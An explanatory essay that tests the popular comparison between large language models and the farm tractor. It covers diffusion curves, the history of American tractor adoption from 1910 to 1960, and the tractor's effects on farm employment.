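# Large Language Models and Tractors: How Far the Comparison with Earlier Automation Holds

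## The comparison between language models and tractors, and the terms it needs

Since 2023 economists and journalists have compared large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with the farm tractor. Over several decades, tractors took over the pulling work that horses and mules had done on American farms, and changed how many people farmed and how much land each of them worked. Those who make the comparison mostly want to show that a plainly useful machine can still take half a century to spread.

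The version of the comparison that others have copied appeared in The Economist's *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence* (July 2023). The magazine wrote that 4 percent of American farms had a tractor in 1920 and that fewer than half did even by the 1950s. The second claim is true of the 1950 census but not of the whole decade. The magazine expected AI to have a muted effect on the economy unless millions of firms outside places like Silicon Valley reorganised around it. In December it granted that the tractor had had an "immense impact on people's lives", but held that "it conquered the world with a whimper, not a bang".

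Human Progress (2024), a website about long-run improvements in living standards, quoted those words soon afterwards and concluded that writers, lawyers and similar professionals are "probably safe from mechanization and automation a while longer". Philip Tomei of the AI Objectives Institute repeated the 4 percent figure in Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025), and the blog beSpacific shared a shorter Economist text with the same argument. The essay *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* includes the tractor among several examples of slow transitions, while Deming, in *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, prefers the comparison with the steam engine.

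After its opening paragraph, the July article barely mentions farming and is mostly about firms. By official estimates only 1.6 percent of American firms used machine learning in 2020, and about a quarter of business workflows ran on the cloud, a share that had not changed in five years. The Economist suggested that firms have less reason to hurry because recent inventions bring smaller gains than electricity did, that competition has weakened, and that heavily regulated sectors, about a quarter of American GDP, change slowly. These explanations may well be right, but they don't depend on how fast the tractor spread. The tractor is also a slow case. The same article reports that electricity spread faster than tractors, that office computers needed only a couple of decades to pass 50 percent, and that the internet spread faster still.

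Human Progress comes closer to giving a reason. It argues that employers bring in a labour-saving machine once it is good enough or cheap enough to run, or once workers can earn enough elsewhere. Early tractors were weak and expensive, and they burned petrol, which a farmer had to buy, whereas horses ate grass the farmer already had. Children could look after the horses, and hired labour was also cheap in the Depression. Language models, however, compete with well-paid people and cost fairly little to run, as the website concedes. By its own rule, that points towards faster adoption.

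### What a language model is

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers feed it very large amounts of writing and computer code and adjust its internal numbers until it becomes good at guessing which fragment of text comes next. They then train it further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own attempts, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a passage. When someone types a request, the model builds its reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it. A model that works this way can draft letters, translate, answer questions and write software. Developers can also connect it to other programs, so that it runs the code it has written or works through a task with many steps. Its answers can be wrong even when they are fluent. Large language models are one kind of generative AI, a class that also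 includes programs that make images, and most surveys cover that class as a whole.

In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat AI in general as a fall in the cost of prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. Examples include predicting which page a search engine user wants and whether a payment is fraudulent. How much this matters depends on how much more prediction people want once it is cheap. When machine arithmetic became cheap, people found a great many uses for it, although Thomas Watson, as head of IBM, had supposedly put world demand at five computers.

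### Speed, scope and the people who did the work

The comparison combines three questions that can have quite different answers: how fast the technology spreads, how many kinds of work it reaches, and what happens to the people or animals who used to do that work. A technology could enter every office within five years and do one minor chore there, or it could take fifty years to spread and eliminate most farm jobs. The tractor's slow replacement of the horse is evidence about speed. Human Progress used it to reassure lawyers about their jobs, which requires at least one further step in the argument.

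The same website also uses figures that differ in scope. It compares American farming, which employed over a third of the labour force and made up about 15 percent of GDP, with a US AI market of some $100 billion in a $27 trillion economy, and concludes that AI is smaller. But the farming figures cover the whole industry that bought tractors, while the AI figure covers only AI sellers' revenue, so the fair counterpart would have been tractor sales.

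Economists' term for a technology of very wide scope is a general-purpose technology. (They often shorten it to GPT, which has nothing to do with the letters in ChatGPT.) The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, give its criteria in plain words:

- The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy.
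- It keeps getting better, and so keeps lowering its users' costs.
- It makes it easier to invent and produce new products or processes.

The steam engine is the textbook example. It powered factories, ships and railways. James Watt made it more efficient, and later engineers used high-pressure steam to make it small enough to drive a vehicle. It also prompted inventions by people who did not build engines, such as those who worked out how to drive a ship with one. The zip fastener, by contrast, is used on clothes, bags and tents but has prompted little invention in those trades.

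That last criterion matters most economically. *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse* (Bresnahan, 2012) describes it as enabling "complementary innovation". Much of the literature uses the term co-invention, meaning the new products, procedures and forms of organisation that users must devise before the technology becomes profitable. Improvements in the technology encourage users to invent, and their inventions make further improvements worthwhile. According to Agrawal and colleagues, this loop separates general-purpose technologies from other useful ones. But Jovanovic and Rousseau point out that most technologies meet each criterion to some degree, so the distinction is not sharp. Whether AI is a general-purpose technology is debatable, and whether language models or the tractor qualify is even more so.

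A technology that eventually spreads across the economy may have only small effects at first. According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam did not noticeably raise British productivity until after 1830, because the sectors that first used it were a small part of the economy.

### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users and uses over time. The share of possible users who have adopted it often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. The usual explanation is that people learn about a new technology from those who already have it, so adoption is slow while there are few users to learn from and slows again once most people have learned.

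Everett Rogers, who popularised the study of diffusion in 1962, divided adopters by when they adopt: innovators (2.5 percent), early adopters (13.5), an early and a late majority (34 each) and laggards (16). He set these percentages by cutting a bell curve at fixed distances from its average, so they would be the same for any technology with bell-shaped adoption, though Arena Magazine presents it as remarkable that they hold for one innovation after another. The bell curve shows how many people adopt each year, and its running total is the S-curve.

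The formula most often used for the S is the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, counted from a chosen year zero, and P(t) is the share of possible users who have the technology in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which the spread stops, and e is a fixed number, about 2.718. The constant a sets how far the technology had already spread in year zero, and b sets how fast it spreads. The curve reaches half its ceiling when t = −a/b.

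A convenient measure of speed is the 10–90 lag, the number of years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. It follows from the formula in a few steps. At 10 percent of the ceiling, P/K = 0.1, so 1 + e^−(a + bt) must equal 10 and e^−(a + bt) must equal 9. Taking natural logarithms gives a + bt = −ln 9, or about −2.197. At 90 percent the same steps give a + bt = +2.197. Between those dates a + bt has therefore grown by 4.394, and since it grows by b each year,

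10–90 lag = 2 ln 9 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

With b = 0.1 the lag is about 44 years, and with b = 0.4 it is 11.

As an illustration, if we take "fewer than half" to mean exactly half in 1950 and assume that every farm would eventually have had a tractor, The Economist's two tractor figures give a b of about 0.106 and a lag of a little over 41 years, beginning in 1929. With a ceiling of 80 percent of farms, the lag drops to about 38 years. Two points and an assumed ceiling always fix a logistic curve exactly, so this calculation does not test whether the logistic shape suits tractors.

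The lag leaves out the time before the 10 percent mark, which was long for the tractor. Historians who credit the British engineer Richard Trevithick date the machine to 1812, and those who credit John Froelich date it to the early 1890s. A later starting date is also possible. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* points out that steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machinery damages the soil, and that the tractor took off only with the internal combustion engine. The starting date for language models is also unclear. They are a few years old as a consumer product, but Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI merely extends the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s.

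Another weakness of estimates made early in a technology's spread is that the data can give a fair idea of b but almost none of K. While P is small compared with K, the formula behaves almost exactly like steady exponential growth at rate b, whatever the ceiling. A technology that takes ten years to reach a ceiling of 20 percent therefore looks at first much like one that takes ten years to reach a ceiling of 90 percent.

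Expecting AI to spread gradually does not mean expecting it to spread at the tractor's pace, either. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* says electricity took up to forty years, but forecasts that AI will be quicker. The IMF article notes that computing raised productivity much sooner than steam had, and that AI's effects may be felt sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies if it follows computing. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a November 2026 talk to historians, Lee Vinsel described the uptake of generative AI so far as entirely ordinary: early users show what is possible, others try it, and people keep what proves useful. He did not specify how many years this process takes.

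### What counts as adoption

"Adoption" can mean that someone has tried a technology, that they own it, or that they do most of their work with it. The last is intensity of use, and it usually lags well behind the others. Suppose half of all farms own a tractor, and on those farms the tractor does half the pulling while horses do the rest. If all farms are the same size, tractors do 25 percent of the pulling. But farms vary in size, and if the big ones buy first, a count of farms with tractors understates how much land the tractors cover.

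Researchers use different measures for different machines, which makes adoption speeds hard to compare. The Economist counted farms with tractors. Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked electricity by its share of factory horsepower, and computers by the share of equipment and software in the capital stock. Human Progress also uses horsepower, noting that American farms in the 1930s still had more horsepower in animals than in machines.

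Even "using the internet" covered different kinds of use, and a single adoption figure would have hidden where each was more common. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of 86,879 American business establishments in 2000. Establishments in big cities were more likely to have advanced applications that take expertise to install, such as software for managing a whole firm's resources. Basic applications, such as email and web browsing, were somewhat more common outside the big cities, where cheap communication with distant firms was worth more. A system may also fail to pay for itself once installed. Research on electronic medical records, which the same economists cite, found that hospitals without a large local pool of health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs, and little benefit, six years after adopting them.

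The gap between trying a technology and relying on it is probably wider for language models than it ever was for tractors. A tractor cost a farmer a lot of money, so owning one implied some intention to use it, while anyone can open a free chatbot account and never use it again. Comparing the share of people who have tried a chatbot with the share of farms that owned a tractor therefore exaggerates chatbot adoption. The gap also explains how The Economist could write in one article that ChatGPT had been the fastest-growing app in history until that month and that firms were slow to adopt new technology, since the first claim was about consumers and the second about businesses. Vinsel adds that when managers impose a tool on their staff, the decision to adopt it is really the managers', so the number of users is weak evidence of what the staff think of it.

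### Substitutes, complements and new tasks

A substitute is an input that replaces another. The tractor was a substitute for the horse because a farmer with a tractor needed fewer horses. A language model is a substitute for a translator when a client sends it a text that would otherwise have gone to the translator.

A complement is an input that makes another input more valuable. A tractor makes a worker who can drive and repair it more valuable, and a language model may do the same for a translator who can check its drafts quickly and take on more clients. The same machine can be a complement to some workers in a trade and a substitute for others, and the balance can shift as the machine improves.

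Displacement is the transfer of tasks from people to machines. A person can lose tasks without losing their job. For example, a clerk who no longer types letters may still be employed to answer the telephone. Total employment can hold up during displacement if cheaper production raises demand for the tasks that people keep.

Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. Tractors created work for mechanics, fuel dealers and salesmen, and as farms employed fewer people, other industries grew up with new kinds of jobs. Reinstatement can come much later than displacement and in another town, and the new jobs can go to different people.

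Much of the optimism about AI and jobs depends on reinstatement. In *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, the pseudonymous blogger Polemic Paine (2026) imagines an American farmer of 1790 who learns that the tractor and the combine harvester will one day do the work of almost everyone he knows. The farmer would wrongly expect mass idleness because he could not picture future jobs such as dog grooming and phone repair. The story is a good warning against assuming that the jobs people can list today are the only ones that will ever exist. But its optimism depends on people being able to do some work better or more cheaply than the new machine. The tractor could only pull, carry and drive other implements, so the farmer's descendants had plenty of such work to move into, while his horses, which could do little except pull, did not.

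## How the tractor spread across American farms, 1910–1960

In 1910 American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules, three or four to the average farm, and almost no tractors. By 1960 they had about 3 million horses and mules and more than 4.5 million tractors. Economic historians have argued for decades about why the change took so long. Part of the reason is that the tractors of 1910 could do only a few of a horse's jobs, and manufacturers needed about thirty years to build tractors that could do the rest.

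### From the steam engine to the general-purpose tractor

A tractor pulls and powers other equipment, such as ploughs, seed planters and harvesting machines. Ploughing took the most power, about 60 percent of a wheat crop's yearly needs according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*, and many farmers kept one or two extra horses just for that job. A tractor that could only plough was therefore worth buying if it cost less than the extra horses. To replace the whole team, it also had to haul, sow, mow and harvest. On corn (maize) or cotton farms it had to cultivate as well, which means driving between the rows of a growing crop to kill the weeds.

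From the 1870s, manufacturers sold steam traction engines that moved under their own power. These weighed over 30,000 pounds (about 14 tonnes) without water, sank into wet ground and sometimes exploded. Farmers used them mainly for ploughing and threshing grain. In the 1900s, makers built only around 4,000 a year.

The first petrol tractors, on sale from 1902, were nearly as heavy. Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, reports that the three leading makers built almost 10,000 tractors in 1912, many of them weighing around 20,000 pounds. These machines suited the opening of the Canadian prairie, and their market collapsed with the land boom there in 1914. Small tractors had just begun to appear. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) identifies the Bull of 1913 as the first that was easy to handle.

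Henry Ford's Fordson, launched in 1917, was the first mass-produced tractor. By then typical weights had fallen to between 2,000 and 6,000 pounds and prices were under $1,000. A wartime shortage of horses also helped sales. After the war crop prices crashed, and tractor sales fell too. Ford responded in 1922 by cutting the Fordson's price from $625 to $395, and among the large competitors only International Harvester, a farm-equipment company, matched the cut. Of the 186 firms making tractors in 1921, about two-thirds had left the business by 1924. Gross (2017) reports in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that the Fordson had three-quarters of American tractor sales in the early 1920s.

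The Fordson sat too low to drive over growing corn or cotton. Gross cites a 1922 study that found tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations for wheat and similar grains but only 38 percent for crops grown in rows. According to the study, a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs the tractor could not do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm, so a farmer who bought a tractor would have had to keep almost the entire team.

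International Harvester began work on a tractor for row crops around 1919. Two years later its executives voted to stop the funding, and the project survived only on money the company's president had set aside. Ford had no row-crop tractor project. International Harvester tested its design, the Farmall, in Texas in 1923, built 214 prototypes in 1924 and began general sales in 1925. The Farmall stood high off the ground, and farmers could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit their rows, so the same machine could plough, cultivate and harvest. It also had a power take-off, a turning shaft that carried the engine's power directly to the implement behind, whereas older implements drew their power from a wheel rolling along the ground.

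Other firms hurried to bring out general-purpose tractors and then improved them. In 1927 Deere added a power lift, which spared farmers from raising the plough by hand at every turn. Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tyres in 1932, and within six years 95 percent of new tractors had them. Tyres let a tractor haul loads and, in some uses, raised its pulling efficiency by as much as half. International Harvester brought out a small model in 1934 for farms that had only one horse or mule. In the late 1930s Ford returned to the business with a tractor that used Irish inventor Harry Ferguson's three-point hitch, which keeps a plough level over uneven ground. Air filters also improved. Roy Bainer, an early buyer who became a leading agricultural engineer, recalled that before they did, his tractors lost power and needed a valve repair within a year.

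White argues that tractor design had settled by about 1938 and that tractors changed little over the next thirty years except in size and power. Farmers quickly adopted the new general-purpose models, which rose from 38 percent of tractor sales in 1935 to 85 percent in 1940, according to Olmstead and Rhode.

### How fast tractors spread

Olmstead and Rhode used the federal farm census to find the share of farms that had a tractor, and estimated how much of the pulling power on farms came from tractors instead of animals.

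| Percent | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Farms with a tractor** | | | | | |
| United States | 3.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 46.9 | 72.3 |
| West North Central (Kansas, Iowa, the Dakotas and neighbours) | 8.4 | 26.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 88.0 |
| Pacific | 7.5 | 20.8 | 27.6 | 56.8 | 76.8 |
| West South Central (Texas and neighbours) | 1.8 | 5.7 | 14.9 | 38.4 | 62.7 |
| East South Central (Mississippi, Alabama and neighbours) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 47.2 |
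| **Tractors' share of farm horsepower** | | | | | |
| United States | 10.8 | 40.0 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 96.6 (1960) |

Adoption varied widely by region. In 1940 nearly half the farms on the northern plains had a tractor, compared with fewer than one in 25 in the states around Mississippi. Those states reached the plains' 1940 level only in the late 1950s.

Census data are enough to test whether the spread of tractors followed a logistic curve. If it did, and every farm would eventually have had a tractor, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of farms with one, should rise by the same amount each year. It rose by about 0.15 a year in the early 1920s, 0.13 in the late 1920s, 0.07 in the 1930s, 0.11 in the 1940s and 0.12 in the 1950s. The curve fits fairly well except during the Depression, which halved the rate. During the Second World War the government limited tractor production and turned many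 of the factories over to tanks and aircraft, which delayed some purchases. Tractor production peaked in 1951 at 564,000.

The 10–90 lag, the time taken to go from 10 to 90 percent, is about 43 years in the national series that counts farms and about 32 years in the one based on horsepower. In the farm series, ln(P/(1 − P)) rose by 3.49 in 34 years, from −2.53 in 1925, when 7.4 percent of farms had a tractor, to 0.96 in 1959. The slope b is therefore about 0.103, and the lag is 4.39 / b. In the horsepower series, ln(P/(1 − P)) rose by 4.08 in 30 years, from −2.11 in 1920 to 1.96 in 1950, so b is about 0.136.

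Much of the gap comes from the assumption that every farm would eventually own a tractor. In 1954 about a quarter of farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and Olmstead and Rhode think many of these hired a contractor or a neighbour to do the work. Even in 1969, only 80.8 percent of farms had a tractor. If we assume instead that ownership levels off at 85 percent of farms, the lag from the farm count drops to between 36 and 37 years, which removes more than half of the gap.

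The rest reflects which farms bought first and how powerful the machine was. Large farms led, and in 1940 tractor ownership was highest, at over 76 percent, among farms selling between $6,000 and $10,000 of produce a year. In 1930 about a million tractors provided 11 million horsepower, or about 11 each, while a farm horse or mule provided a little under one. A farm that added an average tractor to a team of four therefore immediately got roughly three-quarters of its power from the tractor.

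In 1940, 18.6 percent of American farms had both tractors and draft animals and 4.5 percent had tractors alone, so four in five tractor owners still kept horses or mules. By 1954, 37.6 percent of farms had only tractors and 20.4 percent had both. Both series exaggerate how far mechanisation had gone on the mixed farms. Even the horsepower series measures available power rather than work done, so it counts a tractor that sat in the shed during cultivating season the same as one in daily use.

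### Farm size and the threshold

The oldest explanation for how quickly tractors spread is farm size. A tractor cost more to buy than a few horses but worked each acre more cheaply, so it paid only on farms with enough acres to recover the difference. If F is the extra yearly cost of owning a tractor and s is the saving per acre, the break-even farm size is F / s. For example, if F were $200 and s were $2, a farm would need 100 acres to break even. Economic historians estimated these thresholds from farm records and compared them with actual farm sizes. For the 1920s, they usually found far fewer tractors than the thresholds implied.

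The best-known case is the Corn Belt, the corn-growing region centred on Iowa and Illinois, which Clarke (1991) studied in *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*. Clarke estimated that in 1929 a tractor was worth buying on farms of more than 100 acres, but found one on only about half of them. By that estimate, nearly twice as many farmers should have bought one.

Olmstead and Rhode raise several objections to calculations of this kind. Researchers disagree about which method had the higher fixed costs, since a tractor is expensive to buy but horses eat whether or not they work. Most studies also find that the two methods cost nearly the same, so a small error in a wage or fuel price moves the threshold a long way. Finally, a small farm could spread the cost of a tractor by ploughing for its neighbours, and between 1915 and 1922 at least 40 percent of tractors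 did some work for hire.

Some tractor owners also enlarged their farms. In a 1916 survey, about a third of the Illinois owners who called their tractor profitable had taken on more land since buying it, about 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas 44 percent had done so. To separate cause from effect, Olmstead and Rhode analysed state data for eight years between 1920 and 1959 with a method that allows farm size and tractor adoption to influence each other. A 10 percent rise in cropland per farm raised the odds that a farm had a tractor by about 8 percent, and tractors in turn made farms larger. But the growth of farms explained only about 8 percent of the tractor's spread between 1920 and 1960. Falling tractor and fuel prices, relative to wages, explained another 22 percent. Most of the spread came from changes that affected all states at once, which Olmstead and Rhode attribute mostly to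 better machines and wider knowledge of them. That is plausible, but their method can't distinguish these from other nationwide changes.

### Credit and risk

Clarke attributed the missing tractors to finance. Farmers with tractors owed the same for fuel, repairs and often loan payments when crop prices fell, a risk they could largely avoid by using horses fed from their own land. Clarke returned to the subject in the book *Regulation and the Revolution in United States Farm Productivity* and in a 1992 paper, *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture*. In the 1920s, farm loans carried about 6 percent interest and rarely ran for ten years or more. In the 1930s, President Roosevelt's New Deal set minimum prices for the main crops, and federal lenders offered loans at 3.5 to 4 percent for as long as 40 years. During the Depression, the share of Corn Belt farmers with a tractor rose from 25 to 40 percent.

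Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005) tested this more directly in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, using county records of New Deal money. Farm loans and spending on public works and relief both sped up tractor purchases between 1930 and 1940. Payments to farmers for planting less probably did too, though that estimate is less precise.

Farmers' attitudes to risk also mattered. Levin and Vidart (2026), in *The Yeoman's Portfolio*, estimated how cautious farmers were in almost every American county by treating a farm's crops like an investor's shares. They took planting safe, low-earning crops when riskier ones promised more as a sign of caution. Where caution was one standard deviation higher, farms had between 0.15 and 0.20 standard deviations fewer tractors up to ten years later, a modest effect. Cautious counties also had fewer trucks and less commercial fertiliser,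 but caution did not predict the number of draft animals or household comforts such as electric light and running water.

Gross doubts that a shortage of credit can explain the Corn Belt's delay. Farmers in the Dakotas were among the fastest buyers of tractors in the 1920s, although wheat prices had collapsed and lenders were foreclosing on farms at a very high rate. By 1930, about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25 percent had a tractor. Both Ford and International Harvester lent customers the money to buy tractors. This is strong evidence against the idea that farmers could not pay, but weaker evidence against the idea that they would not take the risk, since a tractor had to earn back its price at next year's corn prices and a car did not.

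### Wages and better machines

A tractor saves labour, so its value depends on wages. Suppose a job takes 10 hours of work plus $2 of feed and other costs with horses, and 4 hours plus $5 of fuel and machine costs with a tractor. The tractor saves 6 hours but adds $3 in other costs, so it is cheaper only when the wage is above $0.50 an hour. At $0.30 an hour, the job costs $5.00 with horses and $6.20 with a tractor. At $0.80, it costs $10.00 with horses and $8.20 with a tractor. A farmer could therefore sensibly keep horses at the lower wage and buy a tractor at the higher one. If better engineering then cut the tractor's fuel and machine costs to $3.50, the break-even wage would fall to $0.25.

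Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, built a national version of this comparison. Their model leaves out the "frictions", such as credit limits and the time it takes to learn a new technique, that many economists had used to explain slow diffusion. Each year, a typical farmer in the model rents the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land, with no need to buy a whole machine. Manuelli and Seshadri fed in the actual history of tractor and horse prices, running costs, interest rates and farm wages, and checked whether farmers in the model would adopt tractors as slowly as real farmers had.

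The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a farmer can swap one input for another. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated it at 5.46 between the services of tractors and those of horses. At that value, if horse work becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to tractor work, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 68 percent (1.1 to the power 5.46 is 1.68). Their estimate was 1.7 between tractors and labour and 1.1 between horses and labour, so a farmer facing higher wages could replace workers more easily with tractors than with horses.

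Farm wages hardly moved from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. To measure tractor quality, Manuelli and Seshadri used the prices and features of almost every model sold between 1919 and 1955 to estimate what buyers paid for each feature. Their quality index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average price rose only a little after inflation. Anyone who treats the tractors of 1920 and 1950 as the same product will therefore conclude that farmers in 1920 were passing up a bargain.

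With these inputs the model closely follows the actual number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. It does less well on horses, whose numbers fall too quickly in the model after 1940. The fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the stocks of horses and tractors in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity each year to match total output. The real test is how well the model matches the stocks in the years between.

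They then held one input at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it predicts far too few in every decade, with the largest shortfall after 1940. Lafortune, Tessada and González-Velosa (2013), in *More Hands, More Power?*, found separate evidence that farmers responded to the supply of labour. In early twentieth-century counties where immigration had added workers, farming shifted away from crops that needed a lot of equipment and towards smaller farms.

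### The horse got cheaper too

The $2 cost of horses in the example could also change. As tractors spread, demand for horses fell, and so did their price. After inflation, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half what it had been in 1915. Land no longer needed to feed horses added to the supply of crops, which lowered the price of feed as well. If the cost of horses falls from $2 to $1, the break-even wage rises from $0.50 to about $0.67. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this is why so many studies found that the two methods cost about the same for decades. Horses lived a long time and already existed in large numbers, and their price fell until it was worth keeping them at work.

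Olmstead and Rhode studied how breeders decided whether to produce new horses by adapting Tobin's q, the market price of an asset divided by the cost of making a new one. When q is below 1, buying an existing asset is cheaper than making a new one. Their version, "Dobbin's q", after a traditional name for a farm horse, was the price of a grown horse divided by the cost of raising a colt. It fell sharply in the early 1920s, and breeding fell with it. A lasting 10 percent drop in the ratio led to roughly 7 to 9 percent fewer colts per horse.

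From the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of investment in new farm power, except in 1932 and 1933, the worst years of the Depression. Yet in 1925 only 7.4 percent of farms had a tractor. Farmers and breeders had largely decided in favour of the tractor by then, but the animals born in the 1910s went on working. The average age of horses and mules on farms rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

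The market for horses was national, so cheap horses from northern farms also delayed the adoption of tractors in the South. In the East South Central states, only 1.3 percent of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had already halved since 1920. Records from the tractor maker Caterpillar show that dealers in California shipped trade-in horses to the South to keep them off the local market.

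Manuelli and Seshadri dispute how much this mattered. When they held horse prices at their 1910 level in their model, the spread of tractors hardly changed, because the purchase price is a small part of the cost of working a horse. But they changed only the price of the horse, while Olmstead and Rhode's argument also depends on cheaper feed, which is a much larger cost. Their result is also national, so it cannot show whether cheap horses slowed the spread of tractors in the South in particular. Cheap horses probably slowed it there in the 1920s, but they are unlikely to explain much of the national pattern after 1940.

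### Which farms the tractor could serve

All of these accounts treat the tractor as one product that became cheaper or better for everyone. Gross separates scale, the number of farmers who use a machine, from scope, the kinds of farm it can serve. Scope matters because a corn farmer whose tractor cannot cultivate has to keep the horses. In the example, this farmer still pays the $2 for them, so using the tractor costs 4w + 7 and the break-even wage rises from $0.50 to about $0.83.

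Gross compared about a thousand counties in twelve Midwestern states. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for every extra percentage point of farmland in wheat, while the amount of land in corn made no difference. In the 1930s, once general-purpose tractors were common, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. The result holds after allowing for farm size, the number of horses, spending on labour, mortgage debt, distance from dealers and New Deal money. In the 1940 census, which recorded the age of tractors, farms in wheat counties were much more likely to have one from before 1930, and farms in corn counties were much more likely to have one built after 1935.

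In 1940, Iowa had more than 128,000 tractors but only about 22,000 mechanical corn harvesters. This suggests that corn farmers who put off buying a tractor were waiting for a better tractor, not for a machine to harvest corn.

Gross estimates that if tractors had spread in corn country in the late 1920s as fast as in wheat country, 25.7 percent more Midwestern farms would have had one by 1930, an increase of about 6.6 percentage points. By 1940 there would have been almost no difference. This is a rough projection that assumes the effect of wheat is linear, but the gap is easy to see in the raw data.

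The tractor's limited range of tasks also helps to explain its slower spread in the cotton South, where workers picked the crop by hand until after the Second World War. The economic historian Warren Whatley argued that landowners needed many workers at harvest and secured them with yearly tenancy or sharecropping contracts, under which a family worked a plot for part of the crop. Because those families lived on the farm all year, using a tractor for ploughing saved the landowner very little. Farmers in Texas and Oklahoma could instead hire migrant pickers for the season, and by 1940 tractor ownership there was comparable to that in much of the rest of the country. Lee Alston, another economic historian, thinks tractors also reduced sharecropping by making wage workers easier to supervise.

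Gross argues that this order was predictable. Ploughs and harvesters that a tractor could pull already existed for grain, and a machine for one kind of farm costs less to develop than one for all farms. A firm that builds a general-purpose tractor also receives none of the profit that other firms make from new implements for it, so it tends to invest too little. International Harvester nearly cancelled the Farmall, which fits this account, but one company's records cannot establish a general rule.

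### Which explanations can hold together

Wages, tractor quality, horse prices and the range of tasks a tractor could do all affect the same cost comparison, so these explanations are compatible, but they seem to have mattered at different times. The range of tasks best explains why wheat farms were ahead of corn farms in 1930. Cheap horses also mattered mainly in the 1920s. But about two-thirds of the 1959 level of ownership was added after 1940, when tractor design was changing little and farm wages were doubling. Rising wages, together with the wartime shortage of farm labour, best explain the growth in those years.

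The accounts do conflict over whether farmers were too slow to buy tractors. Clarke's finding that half of the eligible Corn Belt farmers should have bought a tractor by 1929 depends on a threshold that does not account for the tractor's limits on a corn farm. Most tractors built in those years were still of the older kind. The four biggest makers produced about 759,000 of them between 1925 and 1930, compared with 146,000 general-purpose machines. Some of the tractors Clarke counts as missing would therefore not have suited the farm. The county evidence on New Deal loans is harder to dismiss. Manuelli and Seshadri's model does not contradict it, because a model without credit problems can match the national total even if such problems held back particular counties. Credit problems and caution probably delayed purchases in the Corn Belt by a few years, but they do not explain why wheat farmers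 bought first, since Gross's result holds after controlling for both debt and New Deal spending.

Manuelli and Seshadri consider only farmers' decisions given the tractors on sale, and do not try to explain why tractors improved so slowly. Their argument is therefore compatible with Gross's view that manufacturers were late in developing a tractor for row crops. Farmers quite possibly bought tractors about as fast as it made sense to, while the industry was slow to build one that most of them could use.

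## What the tractor did to farm workers, farms and land

American farm employment fell from about 13 million in 1910 to about 7 million in 1960, while tractors were replacing horses. The tractor caused a good part of that fall, but probably less than half. How the people who left fared depended heavily on when they went, because there was little other work in the 1930s, while factories were short of workers in the 1940s.

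### Hours, workers and farms

Olmstead and Rhode estimated how many hours of work tractors saved and converted those hours into numbers of workers. For the period up to 1944, they used a US Department of Agriculture estimate that compared that year with 1917–1921. No official figure existed for later years, so they calculated how much more labour the main field crops of 1959 would have taken at the 1944 rate of hours per acre. The total was 3.67 billion hours, with 1.55 billion before the harvest and 2.12 billion during it. They assumed that tractors accounted for three-quarters of the saving before the harvest and none during it.

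| Yearly hours saved by tractors | Billions |
|---|---|
| Field work, up to 1944 | 0.94 |
| Care of horses and mules, up to 1944 | 0.76 |
| Field work before the harvest, 1944–1959 (75 percent of 1.55) | 1.16 |
| Care of horses and mules, 1944–1959, minus extra time on tractor repairs | 0.58 |
| Total | 3.44 |

At 2,000 hours per worker per year, 3.44 billion hours is the work of about 1.72 million people. That equals 24.3 percent of farm employment in 1960 and 27.3 percent of the fall in farm employment from 1910 to 1960. In most years farm workers averaged between 1,640 and 1,790 hours, so the number of workers was probably nearer 2 million.

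This estimate is deliberately low because it excludes the labor saved by combines (which cut and thresh grain in one pass), corn pickers, cotton pickers and hay balers, although most of these machines worked best with a tractor's engine. Attributing to tractors all of the labor saved before the harvest and a quarter of the labor saved during it raises the figure for 1944–1959 from 1.74 to 2.65 billion hours. The estimate also omits the time farmers no longer spent growing feed for draft animals, about 1.1 billion hours a year by 1944. Adding both would raise the tractor's share of the lost jobs to a little over 40 percent, although some of the feed saving came from cars and trucks, which also replaced horses. The choice of three-quarters is also an assumption, so the total could be somewhat lower.

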